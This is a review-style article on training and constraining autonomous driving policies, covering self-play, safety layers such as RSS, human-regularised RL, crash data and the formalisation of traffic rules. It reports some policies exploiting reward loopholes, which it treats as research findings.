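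Mobileye now trains its driving policy with a method it calls Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI). In *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company describes ACI as self-play on maps of real roads, with simulated cars, buses and pedestrians that can behave in millions of ways. Engineers can add rare, dangerous situations as often as they like. Like Gigaflow, the simulator represents road users directly rather than drawing realistic images. In *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports that Shashua, the company's chief executive, called the method multi-agent RL and said it could reach a billion training hours overnight. That would be about 12 times as much driving as Gigaflow's whole ten-day run. Neither account includes collision rates for the resulting policy.

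Mobileye therefore relies on both large-scale training and a safety layer. A fast system includes the safety layer, while a slower one interprets unusual scenes. In Schwiger's example, a police officer blocks a lane and signals to the car. The fast system can avoid hitting the officer, but only the slower one can recognise the signal as an instruction. The slower system can then make the planner more cautious but cannot steer the car. Mobileye's 2026 account puts safety-critical control under "formal safety layers" without naming RSS, although Mobileye's *Compound AI* still presents RSS as the part of the system that encodes its core safety principles.

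Waymo also has a separate validation layer that checks the learned driver's plans. According to Waymo, it compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A trained checker can take more of the scene into account than a distance formula can, but it can also misjudge a trajectory, so its approval is not a formal proof.

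It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo describes it as independent, but wrote in December 2025 that the large model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the checker in the car relies on similar signals, it could miss the same pedestrians the model misses.

### The dispute over end-to-end systems

A checker needs a list of nearby road users' positions and speeds to apply a distance formula. A pure end-to-end system has no such list, because a single network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. In August 2026, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning.

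Supporters of this approach think that better models and more data can replace much of the engineering that Waymo and Mobileye do by hand. A list of positions and speeds leaves out much of what a camera records, such as a driver's wave or a pedestrian looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can learn to use such details without anyone writing a new rule for each one. Waymo accepts part of this argument and has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, so that the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determines what matters.

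Waymo replied in an August 2026 post that a pure end-to-end system can fail in ways that engineers find hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. Thirumalai also said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo's own design is a compromise in which engineers can train the whole model end to end, but the model also outputs explicit objects and a map of the road, which the validation layer can check.

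Waymo gave no figures from its comparison in either the post or the interview. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start, and concludes that the company's experience does not settle the debate.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, who developed RSS, make a related argument about rare events. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they write that more data and larger models help, but too slowly when the aim is an extremely low error rate in rare, dangerous situations. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they add that end-to-end systems often improve much more slowly than classical learning theory predicts. Mobileye sells a competing design, but a distance formula does have an advantage here, because it applies to a car that brakes unusually hard even if no such car appeared in training. It doesn't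 help with hazards its designers left out, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane.

### Criticisms of RSS

Koopman and colleagues found that the original following-distance formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking. Intel funded their work and employed one of them. The formula compares only where the cars come to rest, which is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, as the original proof assumes. For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 m/s, with the front car able to brake at only 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The rear car would stop more than 70 metres short of the front car, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is slow to react and at first gets about 1.7 metres closer, so the cars collide if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating the gap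 when the cars' speeds are equal.

Another of their objections, that braking conditions vary, is harder to answer. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface and the slope, and on how much grip the tyres are using to turn the car. These conditions can change during an emergency stop. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated a safe gap of about 40 metres when both had good brakes, and as much as 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car on a good surface. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be useless on a summer's day, and even a very long gap may fail. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the front car slides down one side and up the other, then back into the car following it.

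They propose to divide driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits on braking and friction, and to calculate the worst case for each. On a dry, flat road the car could follow fairly closely. Before a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would switch to a category that allows for ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down in case a child followed. The proof then holds within each category, but the car still has only some probability of picking the right one.

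The formulas also need correct measurements. Koopman and colleagues note that there is always some chance, however small, that a series of bad sensor readings will cause a crash. Mobileye handles sensing errors separately from RSS. It aims for zero collisions caused by the driving policy and a very long average time between perception failures. One subsystem uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar. If each missed one critical object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million cases. Conditions that impair both, such as heavy snow, would make shared misses more frequent.

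A model built around responsibility could also produce a car that does not avoid being hit as long as someone else is to blame. Mobileye's fifth rule is meant to prevent this. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* says that human judgement includes avoiding accidents and "not merely avoiding blame". If an object suddenly appears ahead, the car must swerve into the next lane when it can do so without causing another collision, even if this breaks a lane rule, as Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains. This duty is weaker than the basic guarantee because the car plans the swerve on the assumption that the other driver will carry on as before, and it has met its obligations if no permitted manoeuvre exists.

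Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may not have room to swerve or time to stop. RSS allows the following car to assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. At 30 m/s, being ready for a hidden stationary vehicle would take a gap of about 45 metres even with braking at 10 m/s², which they consider too defensive because people commonly drive much closer.

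Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* nevertheless says that a car governed by RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true only under the model's assumptions. The proof requires every road user involved, not only the automated car, to meet certain constraints, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes. Mobileye no longer relies on the proof alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to take no unreasonable risks, and the developer must disclose which risks it considers unreasonable.

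Where to draw that line is partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the RSS rules in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, to work out what follows from them. It interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and notes that the difference depends on what a given society accepts. Mobileye proposes that regulators in each territory choose the parameters, which they can do well only if they know how people there drive.

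## Do human drivers behave as the methods assume?

All three approaches to safety depend on how other people drive. Self-play prepares a policy for drivers who react as it does. Constrained training keeps the collision rate below a limit only in the simulator's traffic. A safety layer's guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within stated bounds, such as the maximum braking that RSS assumes.

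A car trained by self-play may start to cause collisions if real drivers behave differently from the copies of itself it trained with. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, self-play policies caused about ten times as many collisions in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model as among copies of themselves, and longer training did not steadily reduce the collision rate in that traffic. The rate was highest among replayed recordings of human drivers, which cannot react to the car.

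A constrained policy may give no warning before it fails, because its measured cost can stay within the limit throughout training. Rahmani and colleagues write that popular simulators usually fill the road with replayed recordings or simple rule-based drivers. These rules capture the overall behaviour of traffic but struggle to reproduce the variety of individual drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, sets a car's acceleration to

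a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead and s* is the desired gap, which is larger at higher speeds and when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constants a and δ set how strongly the car accelerates and how gradually it eases off near v₀. A driver who follows this formula always knows the gap exactly and is never distracted. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the model in its pure form is mathematically free of collisions. A policy trained in such traffic can brake hard for no reason and rarely be hit from behind, so a limit on collisions does little to discourage needless braking.

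With a safety layer, the result depends on which assumption fails. A driver who ignores a traffic rule may hit the ego vehicle, but the ego vehicle can hit a driver who brakes harder than the layer's assumed maximum.

### Conventions that people do not share

Following the philosopher David Lewis, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) defines a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the right is one example. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that nothing in self-play inherently favors one side of the road. If the reward covers only arrivals and collisions, two copies that both keep left get the same reward as two that both keep right. Once one habit becomes slightly more common,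 following it brings more reward, so it spreads. Populations trained separately could therefore settle on opposite sides, and each could drive perfectly in its own simulator but crash head-on with the other.

Designers can easily reward driving on the correct side of the road, but other conventions are harder to anticipate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky expect copies of a policy to drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow, because each copy's neighbours react as it does. Sisask and colleagues found that their reward gave the Tartu policy no incentive to stop at stop signs. The problem also appears in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately.

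Gigaflow deals with this by using many reward terms and randomising the simulated drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms and call the approach brittle and labour-intensive. They prefer to learn the conventions from recordings of human driving.

### Tying the policy to human driving

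Cornelisse and Vinitsky call their version of this idea human-regularised PPO. They first train a network to imitate recorded drivers and then freeze it. This is the reference policy, τ. They then train the driving policy, π, in self-play with a penalty for departing from τ. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π)

L_PPO is the ordinary PPO objective, written as a loss to be reduced, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a sum over every action a that the policy could take after observing o:

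D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) · log(τ(a|o) / π(a|o))

Suppose the reference policy waits at a narrow gap 90% of the time and drives through 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.04 if the new policy waits 80% of the time, and 1.76 if it waits 10% of the time. Small departures incur almost no penalty, so the new policy can still correct the mistakes of the drivers it learned from.

Waymo's 2022 combination of RL and imitation rewarded human actions in recorded states. Human-regularised PPO penalises departures from its reference policy in the states that the policy being trained reaches in simulation. Some of those states appear in no recording, and the reference policy may be a poor guide there.

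Cornelisse and Vinitsky used 30 minutes of human driving to regularise self-play, then tested the result on 10,000 unseen scenes, with one car driving among replayed vehicles. Plain self-play collided in 27.3% of scenes and the regularised version in 14.65%. Imitation alone had a similar collision rate, 14.4%, but reached its destination in only 44% of scenes, compared with 76% for the regularised version.

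*SPACeR* replaces the small reference policy with a stronger model, which has about 3.2 million parameters and was trained on a large set of Waymo recordings. This model receives data on the whole scene, while the policy it guides has only about 65,000 parameters and receives data covering 50 metres around the car. Besides the divergence penalty, the policy gets a reward for actions to which the reference model assigns a high probability. Training took one billion steps.

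The researchers measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares the speeds, spacing and road positions of simulated traffic with those of recorded traffic. *SPACeR* scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for human-regularised PPO. The best imitation model scored 0.766, and recorded drivers scored 0.80 on the sets of scenes used in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. *SPACeR*'s gain over plain self-play was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.729 compared with 0.648. Most of the improvement came from the divergence penalty, and the extra reward for likely actions added little.

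A high realism score does not mean that a policy is safe. In one *SPACeR* example, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the simulated car continued along the road, which was a good choice but received a low score. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to leave the road, a policy that repeats the error scores higher than one that stays on the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also measured collisions, and asked how much human driving is enough. Their deliberately minimal reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training each policy took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They then tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes, among road users replayed from recordings. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a road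 user in front of it.

| Training method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play | none | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human reference | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human reference | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human reference | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% |
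| Self-play with human reference | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third, and more data brought no clear further reduction. The remaining collisions were also milder. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when a collision changes the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h). Of the plain policy's at-fault collisions, 23.3% exceeded this level. With a human reference the share was 2.0%, although this is only one or two collisions.

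Part of the improvement came from slower driving. Discounting favours early arrival, so the plain policy finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the regularised policy. The regularised policy also left larger gaps and yielded at junctions. Regularisation raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. An imitation model scored 0.755 but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

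These results support using some human data, but the variety of the training scenes reduced collisions much more. On the 200 scenes with the most interaction, plain self-play caused a collision in 46.2% of test drives when it had trained on ten scenes and in 4.9% when it had trained on 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the 4.9% to 2.6%.

The human data also came from expert drivers driving Waymo's cars. A policy can learn careful habits from them but not how an impatient or distracted driver behaves. The replayed traffic in the tests included ordinary drivers, but they could not respond to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to real roads.

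Another of their experiments shows how easily a policy adapts to the kind of traffic used to test it. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

Human data seems to prevent policies from developing conventions that work only with copies of themselves. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies that started from an imitation policy and stayed close to it during self-play. Policies from separate training runs drove as well with one another as with copies of themselves, which the researchers attribute to the shared human starting point. The partners were all trained policies, so the experiment did not test whether people could drive with them as easily.

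### Caution and assertiveness

Human driving involves some negotiation. A car that waits until nobody could get in its way may never leave a busy side road, and one that stops unexpectedly may get hit from behind. A car that counts on others to yield makes better progress but risks a collision when someone doesn't.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* varied the reward weights of a single trained network to make it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and tested it on 1,000 highly interactive scenes among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The aggressive setting had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one. The paper suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke dangerous situations. Real traffic might give a different result, because the difference was small and simulated drivers that follow a formula do not lose patience.

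Their other experiments measured how much worse a planner does when it never negotiates. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, cannot change lanes, and cautious drivers who stopped to yield sometimes blocked its way. They compared it with a self-play policy and with a combination of the two, which uses the self-play policy only when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable path. The table gives each planner's average score out of 100 in traffic that mixed all three driving styles.

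| Planner | Scenes with much interaction | Randomly chosen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.6 | 61.1 |
| Self-play policy | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| Combination | 56.7 | 68.5 |

The combination scored best in both sets of scenes, which suggests that a planner can drive cautiously by default and become assertive only when caution would leave it stuck. The scores measure progress and comfort as well as safety.

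### Seventy-eight serious Waymo crashes

Crash reports show what happens when human drivers share the road with a cautious automated car. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo had reported them to the US road-safety regulator for the period from 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026, when its cars probably drove more than 100 million miles.

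| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone else ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| The Waymo was not hit | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Many of these drivers violated the assumptions built into safety layers. In most of the 48 rear-end crashes, the driver behind probably failed to keep a safe distance, and in four other crashes a vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane from the opposite direction. Even a car with a perfect safety layer could have been in nearly all of these crashes, though it would not have caused any of them.

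Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would also have stopped. Only six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The large share of rear-end crashes therefore does not show that Waymo's cars brake too abruptly. The car may have contributed to a few of the crashes. In one, it stopped after detecting a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have been there.

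Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco. It stopped for more than two minutes in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but the driver of a fifth tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for over eight minutes.

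In both cases the car stopped, as it usually does in a fail-safe manoeuvre. Whether this is safe depends on where the car stands and whether approaching drivers notice it in time. Human expectations matter as well as the law. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith was asked about a Waymo that another vehicle hit in a no-stopping zone. He said one could ask whether stopping there was legal, or whether a taxi would have stopped there.

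The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica. Driving at 17 mph was legal, but it may have been too fast while parents were dropping off children.

This review relies largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes and, like the rest of the fleet's record, cannot show what RL contributed.

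### Speed controllers on Interstate 24

An earlier experiment tested policies trained by RL among human drivers on a motorway. In November 2022, a group of universities ran 100 cars for five days on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and traffic further back comes to a halt for no visible reason. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb such a wave before it reaches the drivers behind.

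The researchers limited what could go wrong. The automation controlled only the cars' speed, according to Jang and colleagues. Volunteer drivers took part, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, so a person was at the wheel to steer. One type of RL controller set the car's acceleration, while another worked through the car's adaptive cruise control, a standard system for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. A central server suggested target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old.

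Jang and colleagues trained the controllers with PPO in a one-lane simulator. The lead car repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and the simulated human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The team chose the model's settings so that small slowdowns would grow into waves, as they do on real roads, and added random variation to the drivers' acceleration. They also tested the controllers with cars changing lanes, because a controlled car that drives steadily and leaves a large gap gives others room to cut in.

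In a simulated bottleneck, one of the RL controllers improved fuel economy by 6.7% and let 14.7% more traffic through. On the motorway, field data suggested energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars and smaller waves, according to BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account. The motorway results cannot be attributed to RL alone, because the cars used a variety of control algorithms (INFORMS, 2023).

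This supports using simple driver models to study traffic flow, which depends on the average behaviour of many drivers. But one driver who looks away for two seconds can cause a collision, and the Interstate 24 experiment was not designed to test how the controllers would handle that.

### Evidence from real drivers

The most direct way to test whether a policy shares human conventions would be to have people drive alongside it. In a driving simulator, volunteers could meet other cars at merges and junctions without knowing whether a person or the policy controlled them. Researchers could compare how often the volunteers braked hard, misjudged who would go first or crashed in each case. Such experiments are expensive, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* notes that researchers increasingly replace people with networks trained to imitate them. If such a network misses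 a convention, a policy that violates that convention can still pass the test.

For constrained training, researchers could train a policy under a collision limit in one traffic model, then measure its collision rate in several others, including some built by teams not involved in the training. If the policy exceeded the limit in any of them, that would show that meeting the limit depends on the choice of traffic model. A policy that stayed within the limit in all of them would still need testing on the road.

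The useful evidence for a safety layer is how often people exceed each assumed bound, measured separately for different regions, weather and types of road. Such evidence is limited so far, but the pedestrian results from Koschi and Althoff's road tests suggest that people can exceed even carefully chosen bounds quite often.

To find out whether automated cars brake too readily, researchers would need to know the number of rear-end crashes per mile for automated and human-driven cars on the same roads, how hard each car braked beforehand, and what it was braking for. If automated cars were hit more often after braking for something that wasn't there, this braking would be causing crashes even when the driver behind was legally at fault.

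## Can traffic law be written so that a policy obeys it?

Traffic law specifies many things that self-play leaves open, such as which side of the road to use and who goes first at a junction. But lawmakers wrote it for people, who can judge what "a sufficient distance" means and recognise when a rule does not apply. A program needs definitions it can compute from positions, speeds and a map. Without them, it learns only the rules its reward happens to enforce.

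### Which rules emerge without being written down

Sisask and colleagues want to deploy a self-play policy on real roads in Tartu, so they checked which traffic rules their policy had learned. It had trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving on a map with 436 km of lanes, without any recordings of human drivers. They tested it on CARLA routes and in scenarios they built on the Tartu map.

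At red lights, the policy sometimes drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty and got it to its next waypoint sooner than waiting. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would close this loophole.

In most of the other red-light violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu reward permits this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction by then. The researchers cannot explain why Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights with what they believe was a very similar reward.

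The reward gave no incentive to stop at stop signs because the Tartu map stores them and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line and did not penalise cars for crossing one. Only the risk of a collision could make a car stop there, and the policy learned to stop only when another vehicle was approaching. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

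- in 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none whose path mattered
- in 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign
- in 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation

The policy had not learned who has priority either. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one of the 63 encounters. Driving this way works among copies of the same policy because either car will give way if necessary, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

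The policy was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenarios, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. But it reliably learned to turn from the correct lane, failing once in 128 attempts.

Sisask and colleagues expect longer training and larger networks to help, but they also want to build the traffic code into the training explicitly. Some rules would be simple to add, for example by penalizing the policy for driving past a pedestrian waiting to cross. Others are harder, and the researchers have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line.

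### From legal text to a formula

Researchers who formalise traffic law often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set out a method for German rules on dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do), and add any exceptions to the premise. They then break both parts down into predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the car is crossing a lane boundary". The result has the form

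G(premise ⇒ conclusion)

where G means "always" and ⇒ means "implies".

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The rule has no premise, so the simplest version is

G(keeps_safe_distance)

This is too strict, because another driver can cut in and take the gap away. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that allows for this:

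G(in_same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, t_c](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", P means "at the previous moment" and O[0, t_c] means "at some point in the last t_c seconds". The expression "cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. The whole formula therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in less than t_c seconds ago. If t_c is 3 seconds, the car has 3 seconds to restore the gap.

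The program still needs a number for the safe distance. According to a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a German rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 metres at 108 km/h. At that speed, the RSS formula gives 21 to 94 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. Esterle and colleagues use a formula from earlier research and add a reaction time of one second, but they note that the law does not define how hard the car ahead might brake.

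Court rulings fill some of these gaps. The regulations allow a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, and a German court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they applied the lorry figure. The regulations also do not define overtaking. A 1968 ruling established that passing a vehicle counts as overtaking, even if the driver never returns to the original lane.

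Esterle and colleagues then tested their formulas on recordings of human drivers at merges in Germany and China. They would have suspected a mistake in any formula that nearly every driver violated all the time. Drivers kept less than the safe distance about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. A policy that imitates people will therefore learn to break these rules, as the researchers defined them, fairly often.

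### Measuring how well a car keeps a rule

A formula that is only true or false gives a learning program little to work with. A car 1 metre too close and a car 30 metres too close both break the rule, and a car that still keeps it gets no warning as the gap shrinks. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuously changing quantities, solves this with a number called *robustness*. Robustness is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size is the margin. Programs calculate it as follows:

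- "the gap is at least d": the gap minus d
- "not A": the robustness of A with its sign reversed
- "A and B": the smaller of the two values
- "A or B": the larger of the two values
- "always A": the smallest value of A over the whole period
- "eventually A": the largest value of A over the whole period

Suppose the required gap is 54 metres and a car's gap is 60, then 56, then 50 metres. The margins are +6, +2 and −4 metres, and the robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the smallest of these, −4. A car that stays 20 metres behind throughout has a robustness of −34.

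When this number is used as a reward, it falls before the car breaks the rule, so the policy can learn from drives without any violation. But unless the designer caps it, a car can keep increasing its reward by dropping further behind the car ahead. Margins for different rules also come in different units, such as metres and km/h, so the designer must decide how many metres of following distance should count as much as one km/h of speeding.

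### Rule robustness as a reward

Huang and colleagues used robustness to look beyond their planner's usual horizon. The planner looks only 2 seconds ahead, so it may detect a coming violation too late to prevent it. For example, a car may be overtaking a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign appears ahead. Every path the planner generates is legal for the next 2 seconds, but by the time the sign is close, the car can neither finish overtaking nor get back into the right-hand lane.

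In their system, RL does not choose the car's actions. The planner generates a set of possible paths, discards those that the car cannot physically drive or that would cause a collision, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. RL trains only the critic, which estimates how well the car will keep the rule later on, and the planner includes this estimate in the cost. Huang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three rules:

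1. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. Stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.
3. Do not drive faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left, except in congestion or slow traffic.

The reward also needed a term for progress. A car close to its destination has fewer steps left in which to collect reward, so without this term the critic gave those positions lower values, even though nothing was wrong with the driving.

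The researchers used 100 scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and added the no-overtaking signs by hand. The trained critic's ratings began to fall about 70 metres before a sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that checked only the current robustness. The critic's ratings also fell earlier in the left-hand lane, where a car needs more time to move over. At 25 m/s, a car covers the extra 20 metres in 0.8 seconds. The critic may have responded earlier partly because it received the sign's position from 100 metres away, while the other planner detected signs only from 50 metres.

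The critic learned to predict later rewards well for the safe-distance rule, but its predictions were erratic for the rule about traffic on the left, which depends on how several vehicles interact. Huang and colleagues do not report how many violations each planner committed, so their results show that a critic can learn to predict some violations but not how many it would prevent.

### Ranking rules and allowing exceptions

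A broken-down van blocks the lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. Most drivers would check that the road was clear and cross the line, which German law permits in such a case. A program that treats every rule as absolute would wait behind the van indefinitely.

A *rulebook* is a set of rules ranked by priority. When a car cannot satisfy all of them, it breaks the lower-ranked rule. According to Manas and colleagues, Censi and colleagues introduced the idea and ranked ethical principles, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law and traffic law above local customs.

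Ranking the rules does not by itself solve the problem of the van. If "avoid collisions" comes first, "do not cross a solid line" second and "reach the destination" third, the best choice is still to wait, because waiting breaks only the lowest rule. If the last two are swapped, the car passes the van, but it may also cross solid lines to get past slow traffic. The rules must therefore specify when crossing is allowed. Manas and Paschke, whose work the survey describes, write such exceptions into the rules. For example, a car must not cross a solid line unless it does so with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. Their system can then record whether a violation was justified.

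In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) build a rulebook into the reward. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in the lane and staying on the road share second place. Normally, all three rules have a weight of 1. When the car approaches an obstacle that blocks its lane, the weight of the two lower rules drops to 0.1. Leaving aside a scaling factor, driving 20 metres outside the lane then subtracts 2 points from the reward instead of 20, while completing the route and returning to the lane adds 60.

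The experiments used 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, 800 of them for training. Each was an 80-metre stretch of road with an object blocking the lane. Policies that directly controlled steering and acceleration failed at the task, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference. Performance improved greatly when the policy chose a whole path instead, and adding the rulebook improved it further. Most of the remaining failures happened because the car returned to its lane too early.

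This is modest support for rulebooks, since using paths instead of direct control mattered more. The policy also did not have to recognise when the exception applied, because the simulator supplied that information. Bogdoll and colleagues do not describe any oncoming traffic, which is the main danger in crossing the line. Their reward is a weighted sum rather than a strict ranking, so enough small gains on lower-ranked terms can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked rule.

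### Removing illegal actions

The strongest results so far are for ships. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) formalises the international rules for avoiding collisions between two powered vessels. When two ships are on a collision course, these rules determine whether each must give way or keep its course and speed. If the other ship does not comply, a last-minute emergency manoeuvre takes priority over everything else.

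At each step, the program determines which rule applies and searches for manoeuvres that comply with it. It then masks all other actions, so the policy can choose only legal ones. Krasowski and Althoff trained this policy with PPO and compared it with two others. One received a penalty for collisions, and the other also received a reward for following the sea rules. The table shows the results on dangerous encounters they generated for testing.

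| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Collision penalty and rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| The same, with the mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Mask during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The rule reward reduced violations by only about 15%. This result is evidence against relying on rewards alone, but it does not directly test robustness, because the reward used a hand-designed measure of risk based on the other ship's direction, speed and distance. The masked policy never broke a formalised rule during or after training. It reached its goal slightly less often than the policy with the rule reward, and its voyages lasted about a fifth longer.

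Adding the mask only after training nearly halved the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask forced the policy into situations it had rarely or never practised. On 49 encounters from real shipping data, which were less dangerous, the same change reduced the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

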